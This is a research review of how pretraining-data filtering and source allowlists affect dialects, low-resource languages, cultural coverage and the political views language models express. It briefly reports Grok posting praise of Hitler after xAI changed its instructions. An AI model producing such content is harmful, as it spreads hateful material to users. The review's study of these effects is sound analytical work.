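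For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 sentences containing queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, and kept only those that annotators judged harmless. Dolma's toxicity classifier still flagged 7.8% of them, and a version of HateBERT flagged 31.2%. These error rates show that the filters remove some harmless text, but without a matching set of harmless sentences in ordinary English, they don't show how much of the problem is specific to slang.

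Quality filters are a poor test for abuse. *What's in the Box?* (2021), an analysis of Common Crawl, scored pages by how well a model trained on high-quality text such as Wikipedia could predict them. It reports that this screened out many sexual websites but missed much of the hate speech. A filter like this can therefore discard harmless slang and still let through an insult written in good English.

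### Whether removal shows up in the model

An audit describes a dataset, so it cannot show whether a model trained on that dataset is worse at understanding the people whose writing was filtered out. Testing that requires controlled training runs. C4 still had about 280,000 pages labelled African American English after blocklist filtering, and a large model might learn enough from those.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that removing toxic pages made a model worse at recognising toxicity. The evidence on removing dialect and slang is less direct.

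Veloso and colleagues tested whether a model with one billion parameters, trained on the Dolma corpus, struggled with the slang that Dolma's filters rated badly. They measured this in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

A 50-byte sentence that the model gives a probability of 2⁻⁷⁵ scores 1.5. Higher values mean the model predicts the sentence less well. For each slang term with at least ten example sentences, the team compared this measure with the average scores from the quality and toxicity filters.

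Quality scores correlated negatively with bits per byte, meaning the model was worse at predicting sentences the quality filter rated low. (Veloso and colleagues write at one point that low-quality text leads to lower bits per byte, but this seems to be a slip, since their data and argument both support the opposite.) Toxicity scores had no significant correlation with bits per byte. Veloso and colleagues therefore suspect that quality filters, more than toxicity filters, keep queer slang out of training data.

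That explanation is plausible, but the correlation does not establish it. Unusual wording could lower a sentence's quality score and also make the sentence hard to predict, even for a model trained on the whole crawl.

A comparison of models trained on 25 corpora comes closer to a controlled test. Models whose data included a Common Crawl mix generally predicted the slang of every queer community better than models trained on a FineWeb mix. Whichever corpus they were trained on, models did worse on slang from Black and Latino communities than on slang with no particular ethnic origin. But the corpora differ in more than their filters, so these results can't isolate the effect of filtering.

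Veloso and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter model further on 80% of their sentences, and its score on the other 20% improved from 1.61 to 1.34 bits per byte. Some of this gain may come from adapting to short, informal sentences of any kind, but the result suggests that even a small amount of well-chosen text can repair part of the weakness.

Restoring what the filters removed might not work as well. Across the 25 corpora, models that predicted queer slang better tended to score as more biased on a test of anti-queer stereotypes. The correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance. Veloso and colleagues suspect that, if the correlation is real, it arises because much of the web text containing this slang is hostile or comes from outsiders. The further training on harmless sentences, by contrast, improved prediction and reduced the measured bias.

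## Evidence from languages with little vetted text

A quality filter that keeps a tenth of the English web leaves more than a trillion tokens, but the same filter would leave only a few hundred million tokens of Armenian.

When a language has little vetted text, developers usually relax the filter. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) wanted about 70 billion tokens in each of five languages. The best 10% of documents was enough in Chinese, German and French, but the researchers had to keep 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish. They took the documents from FineWeb-2, a web corpus in more than a thousand languages that its makers cleaned mainly with simple rules.

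If a developer's allowlist admits only vetted sources, the amount of edited text a language has online limits the size of the training set. *From Zero to Hero*, by Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026), shows how small that amount can be. One of the researchers crawled Armenian news sites over 15 years. After cleaning, the collection held 4.3 million articles for training, or 3.3 billion tokens. The tokenizer splits each Armenian word into about four tokens, so this is only about 800 million words.

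Most studies of languages with little vetted text measure whether filtering raises test scores. Fewer check whether the language's own topics, dialects and speakers are still represented in the data, and higher scores don't show that they are.

### Finding the language

Before a developer can filter Danish or Shona pages, a program has to find them. Most of the pages it sees are in other languages, so even a low error rate can swamp a rare language with foreign text. Suppose a language makes up a fraction x of the crawl. If the detector recognises a fraction t of its pages and wrongly assigns to it a fraction f of all other pages, then

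share of labelled pages that are correct = x·t / (x·t + (1 − x)·f)

If t is 95% and f is 0.1%, the collection for a language that makes up a tenth of the crawl is 99% correct. For a language that makes up one page in ten thousand, the collection is less than 9% correct.

*FineWeb2* (2025), the paper behind that corpus, explains that f is often low for a distinctive language but rises when the language has a large relative. *CHALIS* (2026) gives the example of "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. Without more context, no detector could tell which language the writer was using.

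In *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked samples of up to 100 lines from 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. Fifteen samples had no correct sentences, and fewer than half the sentences were usable in 87. Much of the text labeled Shona in mC4, the multilingual version of C4, was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

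Such failures are hard to see in a dataset-wide average because large languages dominate it. Across the languages that the volunteers checked in mC4, an average of 72% of sentences were correct. Weighting each language by its size raised the figure to 93%, so a developer who sampled the whole dataset at random would have found few errors.

Stricter detection removes the foreign text but also much of the real text. Kreutzer and colleagues applied a stronger detector to the worst collections in one dataset. The median share of correct text rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall, the share of correct sentences that survived, fell by 77.5%. The Lingala collection went from 8% correct to 80% but lost half of its genuine sentences, leaving about 3,000 sentences in all, probably too few to be useful.

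Language detectors have improved since that audit, but *FineWeb2* still describes the same problem and recommends a second check against a list of words distinctive to the language. This should make the collection purer, but it probably also disproportionately excludes pages by people who mix the language with its larger neighbour or write in a style close to that neighbour, because their pages contain fewer of the listed words.

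### Wikipedia as the vetted source

For many languages, Wikipedia is one of the few public collections of text, and it would be near the top of most allowlists. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) tested its quality by filtering every edition except English as if it were an ordinary web crawl. They removed characters from the wrong script, exact copies and near-copies, which eliminated 29% of all articles and 12% of the text.

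Bots had written much of the removed text. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, had 6.1 million articles and lost 80% of them. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles as exact duplicates, many of which contained only the word for "Reference". Among large European editions, Swedish lost 47% of its articles to near-duplicate removal and Dutch lost 35%.

A small Wikipedia edition is not necessarily bad. Among the languages with the fewest digital resources, 113 had an edition in the study's highest quality tier, meaning the filters removed little. However, those filters can't detect unnatural or incorrect writing. Tatariya and colleagues cite earlier research which found that non-native speakers had apparently written much of the Yorùbá and Twi editions, without the accents and other marks that readers need. Other researchers found that speakers of Creole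 languages often could not understand sentences from the Wikipedias in their languages.

These faults affect models trained on the text. Models trained on the cleaned editions mostly matched or outperformed models trained on the originals, with the largest gains for the worst editions. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) reports that users produced many articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition in bulk from translated templates. It cites experiments in which models trained on such articles, or on articles by bots, did worse than models trained on human writing. It also argues that template translation misrepresents Egyptians, because the articles don't express their own views or culture.

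Mistakes in Wikipedia can also spread to the rest of a corpus, because developers train language detectors on Wikipedia. The edition in Alemannic, a group of German dialects, uses a language code that officially belongs to a variety of Albanian. As a result, the web corpus OSCAR contains Alemannic text labelled as Albanian. A developer who adds "Wikipedia" to an allowlist as a single source would be trusting hundreds of collections of very different quality. Someone who reads the language would have to vet each edition.

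### Quality filters and test scores

Despite these problems, quality filters can raise scores in languages other than English. Messmer and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of five languages, using exam questions, chatbot conversations and pairs of instructions and answers as the reference set. An existing multilingual model turned the start of each document into a list of 768 numbers, which a small network then scored.

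The team then trained models with one billion parameters on 70 billion or 119 billion tokens. With the best filter, a model needed as little as 15% of the training tokens to match the MMLU score of a model trained on ordinary FineWeb-2 text. The improvement was large for Chinese, German and French, the languages with the most text, but smaller for Arabic and Danish, where the filter had removed much less.

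Part of the gain may come from resemblance to the tests, since the reference set included professional translations of MMLU itself. Removing documents that overlapped with the French tests did not lower the model's average rank, so copied questions probably did not cause the gain. The filtered French model still scored higher than the unfiltered one on seven of nine tests, but lower on a test of common sense and a set of factual questions.

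The reference sets were also weaker for smaller languages. The researchers had one collection of mostly human-written or professionally translated examples and a larger one that added AI-generated text with no guarantee of quality. Danish had too few examples for the smaller collection, so every Danish classifier relied on the larger one.

Romanian is an intermediate case. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) used a language model to score a million Romanian pages on FineWeb-Edu's scale of educational value, which was designed for English, and then trained a smaller classifier on those scores. Filtering the Romanian part of FineWeb-2 left 6.4 billion tokens, too few to train a large model from scratch, so the team continued training Llama 2 instead. Training on the filtered text led to higher scores on Romanian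 translations of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag than training on the same amount of unfiltered text.

The filter also changed the corpus's mix of topics. Compared with English text filtered in a similar way, the Romanian selection had much less science, mathematics and technology, and more finance and food. Food had a similar share in both languages before filtering, which raised it in Romanian and lowered it in English. Negoiță and colleagues used different programs to label topics in the two languages, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the same definition of quality can clearly select different subjects in different languages. All three tests were originally in English, so they provide little evidence about what Romanian readers might miss.

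### Carrying a classifier across languages

If a language has too few good examples to train a classifier, a developer can use a classifier trained on other languages. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, selected French text with a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. A model trained on that text averaged 41.5% on eight tests, compared with 40.9% when a French classifier selected the text and 39.5% when the text was unfiltered.

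Borrowing therefore worked, although the small lead over the French classifier means little, because changing the random sample used to train a classifier could shift the French average by 0.8 points. The researchers also caution that the classifier may have learned formatting, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles, instead of anything deeper about quality.

Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, went further and applied English standards directly to other languages. They machine-translated about five million pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. They then trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original pages. Using it to keep the top-scoring tenth of the text in each language raised a one-billion-parameter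 model's average score from 38.5% to about 41%. An earlier classifier that relied on examples in each language performed roughly as well.

They trained and tested those smaller models in English and 20 of the largest other languages. For smaller languages, they mainly checked whether the classifier scored machine-written encyclopedia articles higher than ordinary web pages. For languages beyond the top hundred, they compared the classifier's scores with those of language models. Both checks suggest that the classifier applies its English standards to new languages, but neither shows that using those standards produces a better model for their speakers.

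### Whether regional knowledge survives

Both cross-lingual studies used INCLUDE, a set of exam questions collected in their original languages. Many of the questions test regional knowledge. In French, a model trained on unfiltered text scored 38.7%. Training on only the top 10% of pages, as ranked by a classifier trained on many languages, raised the score to 42.2%, and keeping 15% raised it to 47.3%. A looser filter also improved results in Spanish.

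This suggests that filtering can preserve regional knowledge, but that an overly strict filter discards some of it. However, the classifier's reference set contained questions from INCLUDE, which probably inflated the gains. The transferred FineWeb-Edu classifier did not use those questions, and it raised the INCLUDE score by less, from 28.2% to 29.1% across languages.

An Arabic study gives some evidence on how strict a filter should be when text is scarce. Turki and colleagues compared keeping 56% of the documents with keeping 10% and repeating them ten times. The looser filter averaged 37.6% and the stricter one 37.0%. The gap is not much larger than the random variation between runs, but a second classifier produced the same ordering.

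Sabolčec and colleagues also tested eight-billion-parameter models on CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs in different countries. The transferred classifier led to a score of 61.6%, compared with 61.4% for the earlier multilingual classifier and 59.3% for a version trained only on English pages. They conclude that adapting an English classifier doesn't in itself introduce cultural bias. That seems fair as a comparison between filters, but none of the models compared finished training on unfiltered text, so the results can't show how much cultural knowledge is lost through filtering itself.

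The results for single countries are also fragile. French scores were 64.29% with the earlier classifier and 57.14% with the transferred one. These match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 14, so the difference may be a single answer.

### Curated and crawled text in Armenian

The Armenian news collection is closer to an allowlist than most of the data in this section because every article comes from an identified outlet, although nobody checked the articles for accuracy. Arakelyan and colleagues compared it with text from CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus, by training 410-million-parameter models on equal amounts of text. They also trained models on both sources together and on mixtures of Armenian news and Russian.

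The table gives bits per byte (lower is better). FLORES is a set of professionally translated sentences. The averages cover FLORES and two samples of unseen news, which are the tests where the researchers found no overlap with any of the training data.

| Training text | Unseen Armenian news | FLORES | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and CulturaX | 0.426 | 0.717 | 0.525 |
| News only | 0.419 | 0.788 | 0.544 |
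| CulturaX only | 0.465 | 0.710 | 0.548 |
| 90% news, 10% Russian | 0.424 | 0.790 | 0.548 |
| 75% news, 25% Russian | 0.428 | 0.790 | 0.550 |
| 50% news, 50% Russian | 0.439 | 0.798 | 0.560 |

A model trained on both Armenian news and crawled text predicted news nearly as well as one trained on news alone, and predicted other sentences nearly as well as one trained on the crawl alone. The ranking was the same for models with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that curated and crawled Armenian text complement each other, which is an argument against using an allowlist alone.

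Replacing some of the Armenian tokens with Russian ones made the models worse at predicting Armenian, though the effect was small when Russian made up 10% of the training text. These models also trained on the Armenian articles fewer times, so the experiment shows that Russian is a poor substitute for Armenian, but not that adding Russian to the same amount of Armenian would do harm.

Repeated training on the news collection kept improving results for as long as the team tested it. The average across six tests fell from 0.649 bits per byte after one pass to 0.559 after four and 0.526 after eight. The longer runs also used more compute, so the comparison shows that repetition is worthwhile when no other text is available, but not that it is as good as new text.

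Repeating news articles can't teach a model about subjects the news leaves out. The team continued training Google's Gemma 4 on a mixture of 75% Armenian news, 20% English educational pages and 5% code. The model's Armenian grammar improved slightly, but its reading-comprehension score fell from 61.9% to 40.7%. With a lower learning rate, which makes each training step change the model less, the score fell only to 55.0%.

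The researchers then replaced a small part of the news with mathematics and science problems, mostly machine-translated from English. With the lower learning rate, the reading score rose to 71.6%. The model's average on six tests reached 50.0%, compared with 47.7% before any Armenian training and 46.2% after training on the news mixture. Some of the gain may come from practice with the problems' question-and-answer format.

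Translation is therefore a practical way to fill gaps in a short list of sources, and the improvement extended to exam questions written in Armenian. But translated problems keep the topics and assumptions of their English originals. The translations here were also all in Eastern Armenian, so they add no text in Western Armenian, which is spoken mainly in the diaspora.

### Lessons from image models

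The clearest comparison between scores on Western tests and wider coverage comes from models that match pictures with captions. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) compares such models, trained on 10 billion image-caption pairs. Some were trained only on images with English captions, and others on images from the whole web, with all captions translated into English. The team trained each version three times. Scores are percentages.

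| Test | English captions only | All captions, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects and animals) | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| COCO (finding the caption for a photo) | 59.3 | 54.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| Household items in 63 countries | 48.5 | 50.0 |

English-only filtering raised scores on ImageNet and COCO, whose photos come mostly from a few Western countries, and lowered scores on the two more international tests. One model trained on English captions mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. The English-only models identified 62.4% of household items in the richest homes but only 29.9% in homes with a monthly income of up to $200. Training on the whole web reduced this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points.

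With the translated version, every model in the table was trained only on English text, so the difference must come from which pictures the filter removed, not from training on other languages. A language filter is much cruder than a list of vetted sources, but an allowlist of mainly English-language publishers could leave out the same places and households.

A multilingual test set does not necessarily represent many cultures. Pouget and colleagues also compared the models on photos from 36 language regions and found no significant difference when the text was in English. After examining the photos, they concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries.

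Changing the order of training data partly remedied the problem. A model trained on the whole web for the first half of training and on English captions for the second half scored 70.7% on ImageNet and 45.3% on landmarks, slightly better on both than the English-only models. This suggests using broad data first and a narrower selection later, as Olmo 3's developers did with text.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, using 100 billion examples. Scores on many common Western tests had largely stopped improving at that scale, while scores on tests of cultural diversity rose more. They also observed that quality filters may reduce the range of cultures in the data. Three of the researchers had worked on *No Filter*, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

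## Evidence on the opinions and perspectives models express

Filtering may also change which opinions a model expresses. "Opinion" here means a stable pattern in a model's answers, whether or not the model has beliefs. An assistant's opinions depend on its training sources, its post-training and the wording of the question, so comparing finished assistants reveals little about the effect of any one of these. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* similarly notes that a developer's home region affects the training data, the languages a model supports and the moderation rules all at once.

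### Three kinds of measurement

The most direct way to measure the opinions a model expresses is to give it an opinion poll and compare its answers with those of real people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) did this for 60 demographic groups in the United States. The gap between the models' views and the groups' views was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The models reflected the views of widowed people and people over 65 especially poorly.

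How partisan a model appears depends on whom it is compared with. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 43 models bills from Congress, Supreme Court cases and survey questions. On the main partisan scale, most models fell between the two parties in Congress, but compared with 60,000 voters on 46 survey questions, every model was on the Democratic side. Positions also varied widely by issue, which the averages don't show. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

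Political questionnaires require fewer resources. The most popular, the Political Compass Test, uses 62 statements to place a respondent on an economic scale and a social scale, each from −10 to 10. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most studies using the test forced models to choose one of its fixed answers. Models answered differently when they could reply freely, and also when the researchers paraphrased the statements or changed the way they forced a choice. In defence of the test, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on several questionnaires. The direction of a large shift is therefore more credible than its exact size.

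Base models are harder to question than assistants because they have not learned to follow instructions. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped one base model, Mistral Nemo, from their comparison because it always picked the first option. The assistants' answers were more stable, and among the 33 assistants that usually took a position, answers to reworded prompts agreed with the original answers at a kappa of about 0.7.

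The third method ignores left and right and counts how many different things a model says. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked models about the same topic in 200 different ways, split the answers into single claims and grouped claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated

diversity = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

where p₁ is the share of all claims that fall in the first group, and so on. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If one claim takes up 70% of its output and the other three take 10% each, it scores about 2.6. The measure doesn't check whether claims are true, so a model can raise its score by making things up.

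### Further training on partisan text

The best-known controlled experiment is in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023). They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, separately on each of six collections of similar size. Each collection contained left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news outlets or Reddit. They chose established outlets and removed hateful posts to test whether text that most people would consider clean could still slant a model.

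The models generally moved left on the Political Compass after training on left-wing text and right after training on right-wing text. The largest shift was in RoBERTa, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-wing Reddit posts, but most shifts were small. News moved RoBERTa by an average of 0.64 points on the social scale and 0.90 on the economic scale, while Reddit posts moved it by 1.60 and 0.61. Training RoBERTa for longer or on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes.

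Feng and colleagues then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation and hate speech. The table shows how accurately each version detected misinformation and its scores on hate speech against three groups.

| Further training text | Misinformation | Hate against Black people | Hate against LGBTQ+ people | Hate against white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 88.6 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
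| Left-wing Reddit | 87.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 |
| Right-wing news | 86.5 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-wing Reddit | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 |

RoBERTa without any partisan training scored 88.8 on detecting misinformation. Versions with left-wing training were better at spotting hate against minorities, while those with right-wing training were slightly better at spotting hate against white people. The left-wing versions were also stricter with false claims from right-wing outlets than with those from left-wing outlets, and the right-wing versions did the reverse. The differences are mostly one or two points, but they would lead to many unequal decisions in a moderation system that classifies millions of posts.

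Combining the partisan models raised accuracy at detecting misinformation to 90.9%, above the best single model. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to the mix of perspectives. They may be right, but they compared the combination only with single models, and combining several models usually improves accuracy whatever their politics.

The closest thing to a replication on a more modern model is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers further pretrained copies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, each on one of three sets of Chinese text: government-scripted news articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random web pages. They then gave each copy the same English-language post-training. They asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics and counted how often its answer was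 more favourable to the government than the original model's.

All three kinds of text made answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on web pages said yes, but the model trained on scripted news called China a democracy. Since the other news covered the same events, the wording and framing of the scripts must explain much of the difference. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1.

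Both experiments took a model already trained on a broad corpus and trained it further on slanted text, and Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese. The results show that sources can change the views a model expresses, but building a whole corpus from a short list of sources could have a larger or smaller effect.

### Pretraining or post-training

Researchers disagree about which stage of training gives assistants their political lean. Aldahoul and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of three models. On their 2022 voter scale, where strong Democrats averaged −3.06, most of the base models were near the centre. Post-training moved Qwen 2.5 left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 by 1.0, which brought all three close to the strong Democrats. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training creates the lean or greatly amplifies it.

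Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, trace models' political leanings back to pretraining. They sampled six training datasets and used language models to classify documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1 in pretraining data and 4.5 or 6.3 to 1 in post-training data. The Olmo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant, but less strongly.

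To compare data with models, the team scored each dataset on eight policy areas:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 80 documents support a larger welfare state and 20 oppose it, the stance is 0.6. The models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of their training data. This isn't strong evidence that the data shaped the models, because the pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model's views would therefore match almost any of them, whether or not it had trained on them.

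In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models' views on 32 Supreme Court cases tracked their pretraining data but did not correlate strongly with public opinion. However, Llama 3 70B judged which side each document took and was also one of the eight models studied, so habits shared by the judge and the models may have inflated the match between the models' views and the data.

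The disagreement about training stages may be smaller than it looks. A model can score near the centre because it gives moderate answers or because its liberal and conservative answers cancel out. Aldahoul and colleagues found the second pattern in their base models, and found that post-training made the answers more consistent. Ceron and colleagues averaged 2,160 answers to each statement, which can reveal a weak lean even when individual answers are inconsistent. The two teams also tested different models. Pretraining probably gives some models a slight lean, which post-training then strengthens.

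Post-training can change a model's judgements on its own. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, asked models to fact-check posts by imaginary people with different jobs. Two of the assistants were built on the same Llama 3.1 base model. The one trained with an open recipe called Tülu 3 became more likely to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job, while Meta's own version did not. The effect was under one percentage point, but pretraining sources can't explain it, because both assistants had the same ones. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), earlier research found that even small amounts of slanted instruction data can shift a model's positions, including on topics the data did not cover.

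Post-training can also hide a political lean. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) altered the internal states of a base model and its post-trained version along directions associated with partisan policies. The base model's text became partisan, while the post-trained version's descriptions stayed balanced. The paper concludes that the partisan structure survives post-training, partly because an internal partisanship score moved equally in both versions. But the scoring method guarantees equal movement, so this result proves little. The difference in the text is better evidence that balanced answers can conceal what a model learned.

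The results on ordinary filtering are fairly reassuring for a developer choosing sources. Olmo 3's main pretraining data had a left-to-right ratio of 1.77, and the more selective data for its next stage had a ratio of 1.66. The Pile, whose components were picked by hand, had the highest ratio of the pretraining datasets, at 2.55. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation changes the strength of some stances but rarely their direction. However, none of these datasets was limited to vetted publishers, and one that was could easily have a different balance.

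### Loud sources in an open crawl

An open crawl contains text from many sources, but some publish far more than others. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for text that closely matched either scripted news or articles from a Communist Party study app. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which is 1.64% of that part of the dataset and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

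Only 12% of the documents that matched the scripts came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of state outlets would miss most of the copies. An allowlist of trusted sources would exclude copies on obscure sites, but it could still admit the originals, because both commercial and party newspapers had printed the scripts. A curator who trusted established Chinese newspapers might end up with a higher share of scripted text than the crawl has.

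Commercial models show signs of the same influence. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and had nine research assistants compare them without knowing the original language of each. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language, models tended to give more favourable answers about a government in its own language where the press was less free. Good Authority, a political science site, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

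These comparisons can't rule out other explanations, such as differences in what ordinary speakers of each language write. Together with the training experiment, though, they are good evidence that the amount of text a government publishes affects models' answers. Governments may not be the only ones trying to influence models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl contains pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda, almost certainly to influence language models.

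### How many different claims models make

Wright and colleagues measured the diversity of claims in answers from 27 models on 155 topics. Except in the Qwen family, newer models generally produced more diverse claims than older ones, but every model's claims were less diverse than those in the first 40 Google results. GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, scored 2,621, while the search results scored 3,110. The true gap is probably wider, because the method understates the diversity of the search results.

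Larger models produced less diverse output than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material, but small models may also make more mistakes, which the measure counts as diversity. If memorisation is the cause, a large model trained repeatedly on a short list of sources could produce an especially narrow range of output.

In one study, giving a model web pages to consult raised the diversity of its answers by about 70% on average. The increase was larger for countries whose search results were more diverse (a correlation of 0.73). This is the most relevant evidence that a narrow list of sources would narrow a model's answers. But the study used only pages from open web search, so it didn't test a vetted list. A vetted list might also score lower on diversity simply because it contains fewer errors.

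The team also compared the models' English answers on country-specific topics with the English Wikipedia and the Wikipedia in the local language. For five of eight countries, the answers reflected more of the English edition's claims, and the local edition did not have a clear lead for any country. Training only on good English sources would probably make this imbalance worse, while adding local sources might reduce it.

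### Who draws up the list

Whoever chooses a model's sources has some power over its views, and governments and companies have begun to use that power openly.

China regulates the choice of training data. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require developers to use lawful sources and to improve the accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data. They also require services to uphold "core socialist values". The government's stated aims include protecting national security and the public interest. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, developers should sample each source before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

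"Harmful" covers pornography and incitement to crime, but also text that endangers state power or damages the nation's honour. Because the rule applies to whole sources, developers would have to exclude an entire forum if 6% of its posts contained objectionable political comments. Under the document, developers should also use several sources for each language, but sources that have all passed the same political test may not differ much. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes China's AI rules as an extension of its wider system of digital censorship.

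In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. He argued that models trained on uncorrected data absorb too much garbage. He also asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, accused Musk of rewriting history to suit his personal beliefs.

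The following month, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed instructions in the software around the model rather than the underlying model. If so, the episode shows how easily instructions can change a model's politics, but it is not evidence about the effects of training on a rewritten corpus. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, as a rival to Wikipedia. Some of its first articles were close copies of Wikipedia's. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Grok models were on average the most conservative they tested, but could not tell whether sources, post-training or instructions were responsible.

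Wikipedia's own neutrality is disputed. Its policy tells editors to represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources, so an article's balance depends on which sources count as reliable. On a public list, editors rate the *New York Times* as generally reliable and Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger argues that such ratings exclude conservative and religious views. In 2025 he proposed abolishing source blacklists and allowing competing articles on the same subject. Defenders of the list reply that the ratings reflect outlets' records of accuracy and that treating all outlets equally would mislead readers.

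Even people who accept the policy disagree about how to apply it. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, the other founder, objected that the article on the Gaza genocide stated as fact that Israel was committing genocide, even though governments and others contested this. Many editors replied that the article followed the weight of expert opinion and that politicians' denials did not deserve equal standing.

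In a 2018 paper, Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on US politics from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats on average, but the difference shrank as articles went through more revisions. This suggests that open argument can make an article more balanced, at least on subjects that attract enough editors.

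Some developers exclude sources to resist political control. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda from its training data. The paper argues that Russian authorities suppress accounts that contradict the official one, so the Russian-language web gives a false impression of agreement on some topics. That is a good reason to give less weight to how many pages support a view. But deciding which topics and sites to filter is still a political judgement, and users can only assess it if the developer publishes a list of them.

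### Fewer sources and fewer views

The simplest objection to a trusted list is that fewer sources mean fewer viewpoints. The opposite argument is that an edited source can report several views fairly, while a web crawl repeats whichever view its most active publishers promote. Suppose 97 of 100 web pages on a dispute take the government's side, and the other three each present a different view. Those pages would score about 1.2 on the diversity measure that Wright and colleagues used, while a single encyclopedia article that gave all four views equal space would score 4.

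The example shows that the number of documents is a poor guide to the number of views. It also shows a weakness in the case for edited sources. An editor who followed Wikipedia's policy would not give all four views equal space, and a view that reliable sources ignore might not appear at all, however many people hold it. Because the list includes little personal writing, the remaining accounts of minority views may come mostly from outsiders.

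A model may also be able to describe a view without being able to argue for it. A model trained on encyclopedias may know that some farmers oppose a water law without having read a farmer's own reasons. Prompting the model to adopt a persona may not make up for this. Santurkar and colleagues found that models still misrepresented groups' opinions when told to answer as members of those groups, although *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) recommends persona prompting as a cheaper alternative to pretraining on diverse data for obtaining different perspectives.

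A large and varied list of trusted sources could avoid much of this harm if it included advocacy groups, local newspapers and oral histories from several sides. A short list of prestigious publishers probably would not, even if they were all accurate.

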